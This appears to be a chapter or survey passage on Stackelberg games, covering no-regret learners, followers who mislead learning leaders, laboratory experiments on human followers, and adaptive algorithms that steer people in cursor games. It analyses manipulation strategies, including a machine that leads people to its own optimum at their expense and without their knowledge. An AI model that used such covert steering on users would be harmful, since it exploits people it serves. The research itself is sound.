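A leader who commits to X, Y or any fixed mixture gets at most 2. Suppose instead that it plays X for 500 rounds and then Y for 500, against a learner that always picks the action with the highest total so far. The learner plays Left for the first 500 rounds, by which time Left's total is 550, Right's is 500 and Middle's is 0. After the leader switches to Y, Right overtakes Left within 50 rounds, while Middle takes all 500 to catch up with Right. So the learner plays Right for the last 450 rounds, and the leader averages 2.9.

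The learner ends up with 1,000, the same as if it had always played Right or always played Middle, so it has no regret by the usual definition. But in the 450 rounds when it played Right, Middle would have given it twice the payoff. It still chose Right because Middle's record included poor results from the first 500 rounds.

A no-swap-regret algorithm has to do well overall and within each set of rounds in which it chose a particular action. Deng and colleagues prove that no leader can average more than its Stackelberg payoff against such an algorithm in the long run. The same limit applies to every no-regret learner that has only two actions or plays a game where the payoffs always add up to the same constant. A leader therefore cannot exploit a no-regret learner this way in Game A, Game B or the Up/Down game.

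A leader facing two learners is not guaranteed its Stackelberg payoff. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which the leader gets strictly less. The leader can still guarantee a payoff based on a weaker notion, in which the followers play a correlated equilibrium among themselves after the leader commits.

Deng and colleagues' leader also has to know the learner's payoffs. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) construct two games with the same payoffs for the leader but different payoffs for the learner. Whatever method the leader uses, some no-regret learner can respond so that the leader reaches its Stackelberg payoff in one game but falls short by a constant amount per round in the other. The leader fails because it can't learn the learner's payoffs accurately enough.

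A leader can do better if it knows something about how the learner updates. Zhang and colleagues give two cases in which the leader can work out the payoffs and then steer the learner. In the first, the learner has two actions and always adjusts in the direction that raises its payoff. In the second, the learner uses a known updating formula with known step sizes. The leader first experiments, then commits to an action that leaves a margin for errors in its estimates.

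Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, are more optimistic about learning the Stackelberg equilibrium against a learner, but the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of experiments needed. Zhang and colleagues interpret one of Brown and colleagues' positive results as applying to learners with a stronger guarantee, no-adaptive-regret. Such learners do well over every stretch of play, so they can't ignore recent changes for long. Brown and colleagues also describe a game that a leader can learn in a moderate number of rounds against a no-swap-regret learner, but only in exponentially many against a mean-based learner. So a no-swap-regret algorithm, which protects a follower from exploitation beyond the Stackelberg payoff, can also make the follower easier to lead.

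It is unclear how far these results apply to people, who have no published updating formula and rarely repeat the same choice thousands of times. They apply more directly when the follower is software. A person who knows that an assistant favours whatever has worked best so far could, in principle, let one behaviour build up a good record and then exploit how slowly the assistant abandons it.

### How a follower can mislead a leader that learns

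A leader that learns from the follower's replies is open to manipulation too. Yu and Chen give this example, with the leader's payoff first:

| Leader's action | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| Action 2 | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

The follower's best response is always reply 1. From an honest follower, the leader therefore learns that action 1 is worth 0.3 and action 2 is worth 0.2, so the pair settles on action 1 and the follower gets 0.1. If the follower instead gives reply 2 whenever the leader plays action 1, the leader learns that action 1 is worth only 0.1 and switches to action 2, where the leader gets 0.2 and the follower gets 1.

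This follower moves second in each round but leads the longer game, because it keeps a fixed reaction rule while the other player adapts. The result is a reverse Stackelberg outcome. The person in Game B uses the same method by refusing the robot's way until the robot abandons it.

Yu and Chen also show how to find the best such rule. The follower starts with the outcome it likes most and plans to answer any other action by the leader with the reply that is worst for the leader. If the leader would still do better with another action, the follower rejects that outcome and tries its next favourite. In simulations with five actions per player and random payoffs between 0 and 1, this raised the follower's average payoff by about 0.22 compared with honest replies. When the follower had to learn both players' payoffs from noisy observations, the gain was about 0.3.

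The method requires the follower to know the leader's payoffs. Yu and Chen argue that a follower who sees only its own payoffs can do no better than respond honestly. This claim seems too strong for a long relationship, because a follower could learn something about the leader's payoffs by watching how the leader's choices change. People also often know roughly what an agent's designers want, such as more clicks or faster deliveries.

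A leader can't tell from its own records whether a follower is manipulating it or honestly has different tastes, since a follower who truly preferred reply 2 to action 1 would behave identically. Freezing the leader's policy prevents this manipulation but also stops the leader from correcting its mistakes. Learning slowly gives only limited protection. In the example, the follower loses 0.05 each time it misleads the leader after action 1, but gains an extra 0.9 in each later round when the leader plays action 2, so one such round makes up for 18 rounds of pretending.

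## Laboratory games in which people follow people or fixed strategies

The theory assumes that followers choose whatever gives them the highest payoff. Economists and psychologists have tested this by paying volunteers, mostly students, to play small games with each other. Players earn points that convert into money, so the experimenter knows what each player would choose if they cared only about earnings. Many players also care about other things, such as whether the leader took more than a fair share.

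### When a player goes first but nobody sees the move

*Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1993) used a game with the same structure as Game B, but with payoffs of 600 and 200 instead of 3 and 1. In one version, both players chose at the same time. In another, one player chose first, and the second player knew this but couldn't see the choice. In standard theory these two versions are the same game, because the second player has the same information about the other's choice in both.

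*Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (Capra, Holt and Lin, 2025) summarises the results: simultaneous play converged to the mixed equilibrium, but when one player moved first, unseen by the other, pairs coordinated on the outcome that the first mover preferred. *Normative conflict and history dependence* cites mismatch rates as high as 60% in other experiments with one-shot simultaneous games of this type, close to the 62.5% that the mixed equilibrium implies for Game B.

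With Cooper and colleagues' payoffs, each player averages 150 in the mixed equilibrium. If every pair coordinated on the outcome the first mover prefers, the first mover would get 600 and the second mover 200, so both would gain from having one player move first. If some pairs mismatch, the first mover gains when more than 25% of pairs coordinate this way, but the second mover gains only when more than 75% do.

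Cooper and colleagues also offered one player a certain payoff for not playing. Suppose the robot in Game B could take 2 for certain instead of playing. If the robot declines, it must expect to get 3, so the person should infer that it will insist on its own way and should go along with it. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction. The outside option changed how people played, but Cooper and colleagues found only limited support for forward induction. They attribute part of the effect to the simpler fact that offering the option to one player makes that player stand out.

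One explanation for the effect of an unseen move is virtual observability, the idea that people treat an earlier move as if they had seen it. In Weber, Camerer and Knez's formal version, players first work out what would happen if the first move were visible. They play that outcome if it is also a Nash equilibrium of the actual game, and otherwise they ignore the timing. In Game B, the outcome the first mover prefers is an equilibrium. In the Up/Down game, Down followed by Right is not, because a leader whose move nobody sees would rather play Up.

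Hammond (2007), in *Beyond Normal Form Invariance*, explains the first mover's advantage by imagining that the first mover could speak after choosing. The only credible message would be "I chose my own way, so choose it too". Both players can work this out, so the first mover doesn't need to send the message.

Timing might do more than lead players to the first mover's favourite equilibrium. Weber, Camerer and Knez (2004), in *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and “Weak Link” Coordination Games*, tested this with games in which a group's result depends on its lowest contribution. All the players in these games prefer the same equilibrium, so knowing who went first doesn't favour anyone. Timing still had a small effect on behaviour. Li (2007), in *Are there timing effects in coordination game experiments?*, attributes this effect to players keeping the same partners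 throughout. The effect vanished when Li matched players at random for each round.

Timing can also matter in games with only one equilibrium, though not always as virtual observability suggests. Capra and colleagues had people play the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each claim an amount between 4 and 8. Both receive the lower claim, but the player who made it gets a bonus and the other pays a penalty. Each gains by slightly undercutting the other, so in the only equilibrium both claim 4. A first mover who imagined that the other player could see and undercut the claim should claim 8, because the other player would then undercut a higher claim.

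First movers instead claimed less than second movers, averaging 5.57 compared with 6.14, and 37% of them chose the equilibrium claim of 4, compared with 15% of second movers. Each person made one decision per game and received no feedback between games, so experience can't explain the difference. In a trust game with the same participants, in which one player invests and the other decides how much to return, Capra and colleagues found no significant effect of timing.

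The evidence for an unseen leader is therefore strongest in games like Game B, where the players badly need a way to decide whose preference prevails. For games like Up/Down, it gives little reason to expect a person to go along with an agent merely because the agent chose first.

### Choosing as if the other player could foresee the choice

People may reason like leaders even when nobody moves first. The psychologists Andrew Colman, Briony Pulford and Catherine Lawrence call this strong Stackelberg reasoning. Each player imagines that the other will anticipate any choice and give the best reply, and then picks the option that would turn out best for themselves. The theory makes a prediction only if the two players' resulting choices form a Nash equilibrium.

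In Game A, a player who reasons this way chooses A, as nearly everyone does in practice. *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* (Pulford, Colman and Lawrence, 2014) cites an earlier experiment with a game of this form, in which more than 96% of players coordinated on the better match. Two people who both know the payoffs of Game A therefore gain very little from having a leader. The result doesn't show how the players reasoned, because several other theories also predict A.

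Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014), in *Explaining Strategic Coordination*, designed 12 games in which the theories predict different choices. Their first experiment had 68 participants, who each made one choice per game without feedback. They were paid £3 plus up to £5 more, depending on their score in one randomly selected game. Here are the participant's own payoffs in one of the games:

| Participant's choice | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C | Average |
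|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.33 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.00 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 |

The other player's best reply is always to choose the same letter. A participant who expects the other player to anticipate their choice therefore chooses A, which gives them 3 rather than the 2 from B or C. One who treats the other's three choices as equally likely chooses B, which has the best average. One who wants the highest total for the pair chooses C, because both choosing C gives them 7 together. Of the 68 participants, 25 chose A, 28 chose B and 15 chose C, a split that doesn't differ significantly from random choice.

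The patterns across all the games were clearer. The figures for games with three options include an adjustment for cases where two theories predicted the same choice:

| How the participant may have reasoned | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| The other's choices are all equally likely | 37% | 46% |
| The other will anticipate my choice | 31% | 18% |
| We should get the highest total | 20% | 27% |
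| The other thinks my choices are all equally likely | 11% | 9% |

People chose like Stackelberg leaders less often than the 25% that random choice among four options would produce. Colman and colleagues suggest that Stackelberg reasoning is too demanding in larger games. In the same game, 79% of participants reported using two or more reasons for their choice, most commonly avoiding the worst payoff. A second experiment with 59 people gave almost the same results. Colman and colleagues conclude that each of the main theories explains part of the behaviour.

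The size of the payoff also mattered. In the first experiment by Pulford and colleagues, 72 people played 12 symmetric games, each with the same partner throughout, and earned the average of their payoffs, which ranged from zero to £5 per game. The analysis excludes two games because the Stackelberg choice in them was at least as good as every alternative whatever the partner did. Strong Stackelberg reasoning predicts a choice in six of the remaining ten. Between 78% and 89% of players made the predicted choice in the four games where the predicted outcome paid each player 3, but only 21% and 39% did in the two where it paid each player 1.

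A second experiment with 127 people and 14 new games found the same reluctance. Participants made the Stackelberg choice 67% of the time in games where the theory makes a prediction and 46% in games where it doesn't. In the one game where the predicted outcome paid each player only 1, 28% chose it. Pulford and colleagues acknowledge that symmetric games can't properly separate the theories, because a player who wants the highest total would often make the same choice. Colman and colleagues' asymmetric games are better evidence, and they show that thinking like a leader is common but far from universal in simple games.

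### How followers respond to a leader who takes more

In the quantity game, the theory predicts that the leader will produce more than in simultaneous play and the follower will produce less. Huck, Müller and Normann tested this in *Stackelberg Beats Cournot* (2001) by comparing markets in which two sellers chose quantities at the same time with markets in which one chose first. In both kinds of market, some participants kept the same partner and others changed partners. Total output was higher in the markets with a leader, as predicted, but leaders produced less than the Stackelberg quantity and followers produced more than their best response. Huck, Müller and Normann attribute these deviations to followers' dislike of earning less than the leader.

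The earlier quantity game, in which the price is 12 minus total output, shows why a follower can afford to act on that dislike. Suppose the leader has committed to 6 units:

| Follower makes | Follower's profit | Leader's profit | Follower gives up | Leader loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (best response) | 9 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 18 |

A follower who punishes the leader by making 4 units, the same as in simultaneous play, loses 1 in profit and costs the leader 6. The leader then earns 12, less than the 16 it would have earned without leading. The first unit above the follower's best response costs the follower little because its profit is nearly flat around that point, but every extra unit lowers the price of everything the leader sells.

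A leader who expects this should produce less. Suppose that for every unit the leader produces above 4, the follower adds a quarter of a unit to its best response. The leader's best quantity falls from 6 to about 4.67. If the follower adds half a unit instead, it produces 4 whatever the leader does. The leader's best quantity is then also 4, and its entire advantage is gone. In the theory's terms, the follower has committed to a reaction rule and the leader has adapted to it.

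Followers in Huck, Müller and Normann's experiment erred mainly towards producing too much, which hurts the leader. Carelessness wouldn't produce this pattern, because making half a unit too much lowers the follower's payoff exactly as much as making half a unit too little. Careless followers should therefore err in both directions about equally.

Similar behaviour appears when players contribute to something that benefits both. Gächter (2009) reports that total contributions in a two-person experiment were lower when one player went first, as predicted in that version of the game, but first movers didn't get their predicted advantage. Second movers were willing to punish a first mover who contributed too little, but not to reward one who contributed a lot. In another version, the results strongly supported the theory when it predicted that the second mover would be the one to free ride.

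The same pattern could appear in the earlier job where a person's and a robot's efforts substitute for each other. The leading robot contributes 1.2 units, and the person's best response is 2.4. If the person contributes only 2, as in simultaneous play, their payoff falls by 0.16. The robot's payoff falls from 14.4 to about 13.4, which is less than the 14 it would get without leading. So a robot that leaves work for the person may not get the result its designers calculated, even if the person resists only slightly.

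In theory, the first mover in a contest for a prize can invest so much that later movers give up. *Contests with sequential moves* reports that later movers instead respond aggressively, and first movers learn to invest less. Leading can even become worse than following. In the experiment in *Competing for market shares* (Hoertnagl, 2019), first movers acted more cooperatively than predicted, perhaps because they didn't know how much their rivals cared about other people's payoffs. Second movers exploited this, typically by investing more than the first mover had.

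Players who can choose when to commit seldom sort themselves into leaders and followers. In most experiments with such timing games, the most common outcome is the one theory predicts for simultaneous play. Resistance from followers may also help explain this, since a player who expects it has less reason to commit early. Another possible reason is that the players have to settle which of them will lead.

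### Commitments that followers see imperfectly

Bagwell argued that even rare errors in observing the leader can destroy the advantage of leading. Huck and Müller tested this in an experiment published in 2000, using three versions of a game close to Bagwell's example. The versions differed only in the reliability of the follower's signal of the leader's move.

Huck and Müller found no support for Bagwell's prediction once players had some experience. Followers generally treated the signal as informative, which gave leaders a reason to commit. One would expect this if followers aren't certain in advance what the leader will do.

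The experiment is less informative about commitments to a random mixture, because a follower can't recognise a mixture from a single signal.

### Followers who make mistakes

Researchers have studied mixed commitments mainly through security games. In the laboratory, volunteers play the attacker and choose a target, while the defender follows a random, computer-calculated schedule, so the volunteers face a fixed strategy rather than another person.

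A common model of how people choose in these games is logit response, also called quantal response. The follower doesn't always choose the best reply, but chooses better replies more often:

```
probability of reply b = exp(λ × u_F(a, b)) / sum of exp(λ × u_F(a, b')) over all replies b'
```

The number `λ` is the follower's precision. At zero, the follower chooses at random, and as `λ` grows, the follower approaches a best response. At any precision above zero, mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. With two replies and a precision of 3, a follower chooses the better one 95% of the time if its payoff is 1 higher, but only 57% of the time if its payoff is 0.1 higher.

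In the Up/Down game, the leader's payoff is 1, plus the probability `p` that it plays Up, plus twice the probability that the follower plays Right. Under logit response:

```
chance of Right  = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(1 − 2p)))
leader's payoff  = 1 + p + 2 × (chance of Right)
```

The textbook optimum is the even mixture, which gives the leader 3.5 if the follower always plays Right. But it makes both replies equally good for the follower, so a logit follower plays Right only half the time and the leader gets 2.5. If the leader instead commits to Down, a logit follower with a precision of 3 plays Right 95% of the time and the leader gets about 2.9.

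| Follower's precision | Even mixture | Always Down | Best commitment | Payoff from best commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.46 | Always Up | 2.54 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.91 | Up 12% of the time | 2.93 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 3.00 | Up 32% of the time | 3.27 |
| Perfect, ties favour leader | 3.50 | 3.00 | Up 50% of the time | 3.50 |

Moving slightly away from the tie hardly helps here, although it solves the problem against a perfect follower. With a precision of 3, playing Up 49% of the time earns the leader only 2.52. The leader needs to make Right clearly better for the follower. At the best mixture for this precision, the follower averages about 0.81, compared with 0.5 under the even mixture. A leader who allows for the follower's mistakes therefore also leaves the follower better off, although it does so for its own benefit.

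At a precision of 1, the leader does best by always playing Up, as it would in simultaneous play. The follower responds so erratically that the leader loses more by playing Down than it gains from the follower's response. So commitment is valuable in this game only if the follower responds reliably enough.

Pita and colleagues, in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (2010), tested ways of allowing for such followers. They based their games on security at Los Angeles International Airport, and 218 people played 2,960 games against schedules from six methods. The experimenters also varied how well players could observe the defender's schedule.

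The method that did best used a robust schedule, which should still work if the attacker picks a reply that is only nearly the best. It also allowed for anchoring, a tendency to assume that all the defender's actions are about equally likely until there is good evidence otherwise. This method earned the defender significantly more than the standard method, which assumes a perfect best response.

Suppose anchoring in the Up/Down game puts the follower's estimate of `p` halfway between the truth and one half. The follower then perceives half the real difference between the two replies, which has the same effect on behaviour as halving the precision. If the leader commits to Down and the follower's precision is 3, the follower plays Right about 82% of the time instead of 95%, and the leader's payoff falls from 2.91 to 2.64. A leader therefore benefits from making a commitment easy to see.

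Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy Against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, calculated schedules for defenders who assume that attackers follow logit response. These schedules did better against human players than Pita and colleagues' method. This supports logit response as a description of attackers, at least in games where the experimenters know the payoffs and can estimate the precision from earlier data.

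That estimate may not carry over to another setting. Multiplying all the follower's payoffs by 10 has the same effect in the formula as multiplying the precision by 10, so the estimate depends on the units and on what is at stake. Logit response also leaves out resentment. In the Up/Down game at 49%, a follower who plays Left gives up only 0.02 and lowers the leader's payoff by 2. A designer who sees people play Left half the time can't tell whether they are confused or annoyed, and a clearer display would help only if they are confused.

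### What changes when the leader is a program

In most of these experiments, the leader was another volunteer who earned less if the follower resisted, whereas a robot has no earnings to lose. People might therefore punish a robot less because doing so hurts nobody, or they might punish it just as much to change its behaviour or because they blame the company that made it. Experiments with only human players can't distinguish between these possibilities.

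The effect of an unseen first move is also hard to extrapolate to games with artificial agents. In Cooper and colleagues' game, both players were volunteers who read the same instructions, so the second mover could assume that the first understood the situation in much the same way. A person who knows that a program chose first has less reason to assume that the order affected its choice.

In security games, people play against a program's strategy that stays fixed during play. An attacker can't make the defender more accommodating by refusing to respond to its schedule, whereas a person in Game B may insist on their own way because they think the robot will give in. The defender's designers also want the attacker to do badly, so success in a security game doesn't show whether a person would be happy to follow an agent that is supposed to help them.

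The measurements of how people reason come from players who could see every payoff listed. Someone who carries a table with the robot HERB has to work out the payoffs along the way, and may never learn what the robot is programmed to achieve. A cleaner comparison would keep the game, the payoffs and the leader's moves the same, but tell half of the followers that the leader is a person and the other half that it is a program. Any difference in how often the two groups resisted would then come from their beliefs about the leader.

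## Laboratory games between people and adaptive algorithms

Volunteers in the follower's role adapt however they like, but an experimenter can set exactly how quickly a program partnered with them adapts and what it takes into account. Chasnov and colleagues used this control to test whether changing only the program's method would move people from one equilibrium to another. They collected their data in 2020, released a preprint in 2023, and published the work in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025.

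### The cursor game

Participants moved a cursor from side to side in a browser window, which set a number `h` between −1 and 1. The machine set its own number, `m`. A rectangle on the screen grew and shrank with the person's cost, and the instructions were to keep it as small as possible. Nothing on the screen showed the machine's number or its cost. The preprint gives the two costs as

```
person's cost:   h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125
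machine's cost:  m²/2 + h² − hm
```

The person's cost is lowest at `h = 0.1` and `m = 0.7`, and the machine's is lowest when both are 0. The person's best response to a fixed `m` is `h = m/3 − 2/15`, and the machine's best response to a fixed `h` is `m = h`.

In each row of the next table, the person makes the best choice given what the machine does. The second row, which the experiments didn't include, and all the costs are calculated from the formulas.

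| Machine's behaviour | Outcome | `h` | `m` | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at −0.2 | Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stays at −0.08 | Machine-led Stackelberg equilibrium | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0.108 | 0.016 |
| Copies the person, `m = h` | Human-led Stackelberg equilibrium | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| `m = 1.35h` | Consistent conjectures | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
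| `m = (5/11)h` | Machine-led reverse Stackelberg equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

### When the machine adapts faster

The first experiment tested the effect of the machine's speed. Sixty times a second, the machine closed a fixed share of the gap between its number and the person's. Each of 20 people played 14 trials of 40 seconds in random order, two at each of seven shares from 0 to 1. At a share of 0.003, the machine takes nearly 4 seconds to close half the gap, compared with about 0.4 seconds at 0.03.

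According to the reported test statistics, people's actions averaged about −0.18 at the slowest setting, close to the Nash equilibrium value of −0.2, and about 0.19 at the fastest, close to the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium value of 0.2. In theory, moving from the Nash equilibrium to the Stackelberg equilibrium lowers the person's cost by 44% and leaves the machine's cost unchanged.

The slowest and fastest settings are easy tests of the theory. At the slowest, the machine didn't adapt at all and stayed at −0.2, the Nash value the experimenters had picked for it, so anyone who kept the rectangle small would end up at −0.2 too. If the machine had stayed at −0.08, the same behaviour by the person would have made it a Stackelberg leader. At the fastest setting, the person only had to find the lowest point of a different curve.

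The intermediate settings are more informative because the outcome depends on how long people wait for the machine to respond before judging a movement.

In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five machine adaptation speeds in versions of the game where the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers instead of one. Each version had 30 participants. Three of the researchers had also run the original experiments, so this is a replication by the same group. With two numbers each, people ended up near the Nash equilibrium when the machine closed 0.1% of the gap per update, about halfway between the equilibria at 1%, and near the Stackelberg equilibrium at 10%. At 1%, the machine takes a little over a second to close half the gap. People apparently judge a movement within about a second, before the machine has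 finished adjusting.

The machine's own cost was lowest at this middle speed, and close to zero. This was partly because the experimenters had placed the machine's optimum midway between the two equilibria. But it still means a designer could sometimes get an outcome near the machine's optimum just by choosing how fast the machine adapts.

### A display that made people worse off

Isa and colleagues also tested a second display in the version with two numbers per player. The first display showed the person's current cost as the size of a circle. The second surrounded the cursor with a grid of shaded dots showing the cost at nearby positions. With the dots, play shifted back towards the Nash equilibrium, and at the middle speed the person's cost was higher.

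This is probably because the computer calculated the dots as if the machine's number would stay fixed. Someone who moves towards the lightest dot makes the same assumption, as a player in a Nash equilibrium does. The dots were accurate when they appeared, but they left out the machine's reply. If they had shown the cost after that reply, they would have pointed people towards the Stackelberg equilibrium.

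A difference in sampling rate may also have contributed to the shift. The software took 60 samples a second with the first display but only 24 with the second. If the machine updated once per sample, as in the published algorithm, it adapted 2.5 times more slowly in real time at every nominal speed when people saw the dots. A slower machine would push play towards the Nash equilibrium regardless of the display, so the experiment can't show how much of the shift came from the display itself.

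### A machine that estimates how the person reacts

In the first experiment, the machine minimised its cost as if the person's number were fixed. In the second experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, with 20 new people, the machine took the person's reactions into account. It began by copying the person, `m = h`, and played pairs of 20-second trials in which its rule differed only by a small constant. It compared the person's typical action in the two trials to estimate how much `h` changes when `m` changes. The theory predicts that a person facing a machine that copies lowers `h` by 0.02 when `m` rises by 0.1, a slope of −0.2.

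The machine then switched to the best rule against a person with that slope, roughly `m = 1.17h`. But a person reacts differently to the new rule, so the machine estimated the slope and revised its rule again, for ten rounds of estimation in all.

In theory, this process converges to a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, in which each player correctly conjectures how the other's action will change in response to their own and uses the best rule given that conjecture. For this game, the machine's slope should end at about 1.35 and the person's at about −0.54.

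The final slopes averaged about 1.31 and −0.50, as inferred from the test statistics, and did not differ significantly from these predictions. The actions moved only part of the way to the predicted equilibrium, ending at roughly 0.25 for the person and 0.33 for the machine. These values differ significantly from both the starting equilibrium and the predicted one.

The machine's more sophisticated reasoning raises its cost from 0.020, when it copied the person, to 0.043 at the predicted equilibrium, while the person's cost falls from 0.080 to 0.060. In the first revision, switching to `1.17h` would have lowered the machine's cost slightly, to 0.0195, if the person had kept to their old rule. But the person's best reply to the new rule is to increase `h`, which raises the machine's cost to about 0.03. The machine had allowed for the person's reaction to its number but not to its change of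 rule.

### A machine that leads by reacting

The machine in the third experiment did allow for that. It again started with `m = h` and played pairs of 20-second trials, this time with slightly different slopes. It then moved the slope in the direction that had given it the lower cost. This didn't require knowing the person's cost or estimating how they reacted.

The predicted result is a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium. Here the leader commits to a rule `r` that maps each of the follower's actions to one of its own. The follower then chooses the action that is best given the rule, and the leader has chosen the rule with that choice in mind:

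```
person:   h*(r) is the h that minimises the person's cost at (h, r(h))
machine:  choose the r that minimises the machine's cost at (h*(r), r(h*(r)))
```

The best rule in this game is `m = (5/11)h`. Suppose both numbers are at 0, the machine's optimum. A small increase in `h` directly raises the person's cost at a rate of 2/15, while an increase in `m` lowers it at a rate of 22/75. If the machine raises `m` by 5/11 of any increase in `h`, the two effects cancel and the person has no reason to leave 0. The person would gain by raising `h` under a steeper rule, such as copying, and by lowering `h` under a flatter one.

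The machine can reduce its cost much further by committing to a rule than by committing to a fixed action. Its cost is 0.020 at the Nash equilibrium and at best 0.016 if it commits to a single number as its action, but a rule can bring it to zero.

Over the ten pairs of trials, people's actions fell from an average of about 0.17 to about 0.04, and the machine's cost fell from about 0.019 to 0.004 (again reconstructed from the test statistics). The machine's slope ended at about 0.53, still significantly above 5/11. Chasnov and colleagues found no significant difference between the final actions and the machine's optimum.

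That last finding is weaker than it looks because the test statistics and effect sizes together fit about 10 observations, not the stated 20. With 20 observations and the same averages and spread, the difference from the machine's optimum would have been statistically significant. The machine probably steered people most of the way to its optimum, but not all the way.

Chasnov and colleagues repeated the experiment with a machine that started at `m = 0` instead of copying, with nine different machine optima, and with cost functions of another mathematical form. In each case, play shifted towards the machine's optimum, so the result is unlikely to depend on one convenient choice of numbers.

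### Why a machine that answers every movement can still lead

The machines that played `m = h` and `m = (5/11)h` both responded immediately to every cursor movement, and they would have seemed equally responsive to the person. The first was a follower because copying the person was always its best response. The second was a leader. If the person moved to 0.1, its best response would also have been 0.1, but its rule moved it to 0.045. The rule was meant to influence where the person settled, and it slightly raised the machine's cost at positions where the person wouldn't stay.

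An observer who saw only the final position could not tell the two roles apart, because when both numbers are 0, the machine's action is also its best response. The observer would have to move `h` and see whether the machine fully copied the movement.

The adaptation rate still matters here, but it is the rate at which the machine changes its rule rather than its action. The machine changed its number many times a second but its rule only after each pair of trials, so the person had time to settle into a best response before the rule changed again. Zrnic and colleagues' proactive decision-maker likewise waits for people to adapt before it revises its rule. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of how machine learning could design social and economic rules, warns that if both sides adapted at similar speeds, the rule would always suit the players' past rather than present behaviour.

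The machine could lead only because people kept adapting. If a person had found 0.2 in the first trial and stayed there whatever happened to the rectangle, the machine's cost would have been lowest with a slope close to 1. The machine would have gone on copying, and the person's cost would have stayed at about 0.08 instead of rising to 0.096. Each time the person made the rectangle a little smaller, the machine could then lower its own cost by changing its rule further. People couldn't have known this, because they saw neither the machine's number nor its rule.

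Chasnov and colleagues describe the outcome as optimising the machine's cost at the person's expense. The person's cost of 0.096 is higher than the 0.080 they would have by leading, but it is a third lower than their cost at the Nash equilibrium. It is also lower than the 0.108 they would have if the machine led by committing to a single number.

A machine can also lead without hurting the person. If it stayed at 0.7, the person's best response would be 0.1, and the person's cost would be zero. The machine's cost would be 0.185, so only a machine with a different objective would do this.

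### People who teach the program

People sometimes lead programs deliberately. In *Rage against the machines*, Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2009) had people play a quantity game against programs that followed different learning rules. Their working paper lists five rules: best response, fictitious play (which best-responds to the opponent's past behaviour), imitation, reinforcement learning, and trial and error. Participants didn't know which one they faced. Many used strategic teaching, choosing actions to influence what the program would do later. Participants could exploit every kind of program except imitation.

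The earlier quantity game, in which the price is 12 minus total output, shows what teaching can achieve. Against a program that best-responds to the person's last quantity, a person who makes 6 units every round earns 18 per round, the Stackelberg leader's profit. They can earn even more by varying their output, if the price can't fall below zero:

| Round | Person makes | Program makes | Price | Person's profit |
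|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 0 | 4.8 | 34.56 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 23.04 |

The person averages 19.2 by repeating this cycle. They give up one round's profit to drive the program out of the market, then profit from its slow return.

A simple imitator copies the output of whichever firm earned more in the last round. Suppose it makes 4 units and the person makes 6. The price is 2, so the person earns 12 and the imitator earns 8. In the next round the imitator also makes 6, the price falls to zero, and neither earns anything. The person can't teach it to cut back, because the firm that makes more always earns more as long as the price is positive. The imitator has no sense of fairness, but it behaves much like the human followers who made too much when a leader took a large share.

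People may also try to lead when the players' interests agree. *A dynamic, embodied paradigm to investigate the role of serotonin in decision-making* describes an experiment with the Stag Hunt, a game in which two players do best by hunting a stag together but can each catch a hare alone. People took longer over their moves against agents that learned than against agents with fixed strategies, and they may have been trying to guide the learning agents towards the stag. The longer times are only indirect evidence of this, because playing with a less predictable partner would also take more thought.

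In *Belief over reward in human and AI competition*, participants who formed more sophisticated beliefs about their opponent's beliefs performed better, especially in roles that gave them more influence over the opponent. The same program could therefore follow one user and lead another.

### Programs that choose between leading and following

A program that always leads may deadlock with a stubborn person, and one that always follows can be exploited. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) studied S++, a program that can lead or follow. It has a set of simple strategies, called experts. Some experts propose a way of playing and punish a partner who departs from it, so they are reaction rules of the kind a reverse Stackelberg leader uses. Another expert learns how the partner behaves and best-responds, as a follower would.

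S++ chooses among its experts by means of an aspiration level, the average payoff it currently aims for. It considers only experts that could achieve that level, and it adjusts the level towards the payoffs it actually receives:

```
new aspiration = w × old aspiration + (1 − w) × recent average payoff
```

Suppose S++ plays the robot in Game B with an aspiration of 3 and a `w` of 0.9. At first, S++ can get 3 only by insisting on its own way. If the person refuses to go along, S++ gets 0, and after four adjustments its aspiration is just under 2, so taking turns is good enough. If the person also refuses to take turns, the aspiration keeps falling until following is good enough too.

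In the game of Chicken, each player wants the other to give way, and a clash is bad for both. In simulations of this game, the algorithm S++ learned to give in to a program that always bullied and to bully a program that learned. Paired with a copy of itself, it tried bullying first and then settled on a fair arrangement. Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms across many two-choice games, and only S++ ranked near the top on every measure.

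S++ was less successful with people. In four repeated games of at least 50 rounds, S++ and its human partners reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds. Crandall and colleagues define the cooperative outcome as the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains over what each could guarantee alone. Pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either.

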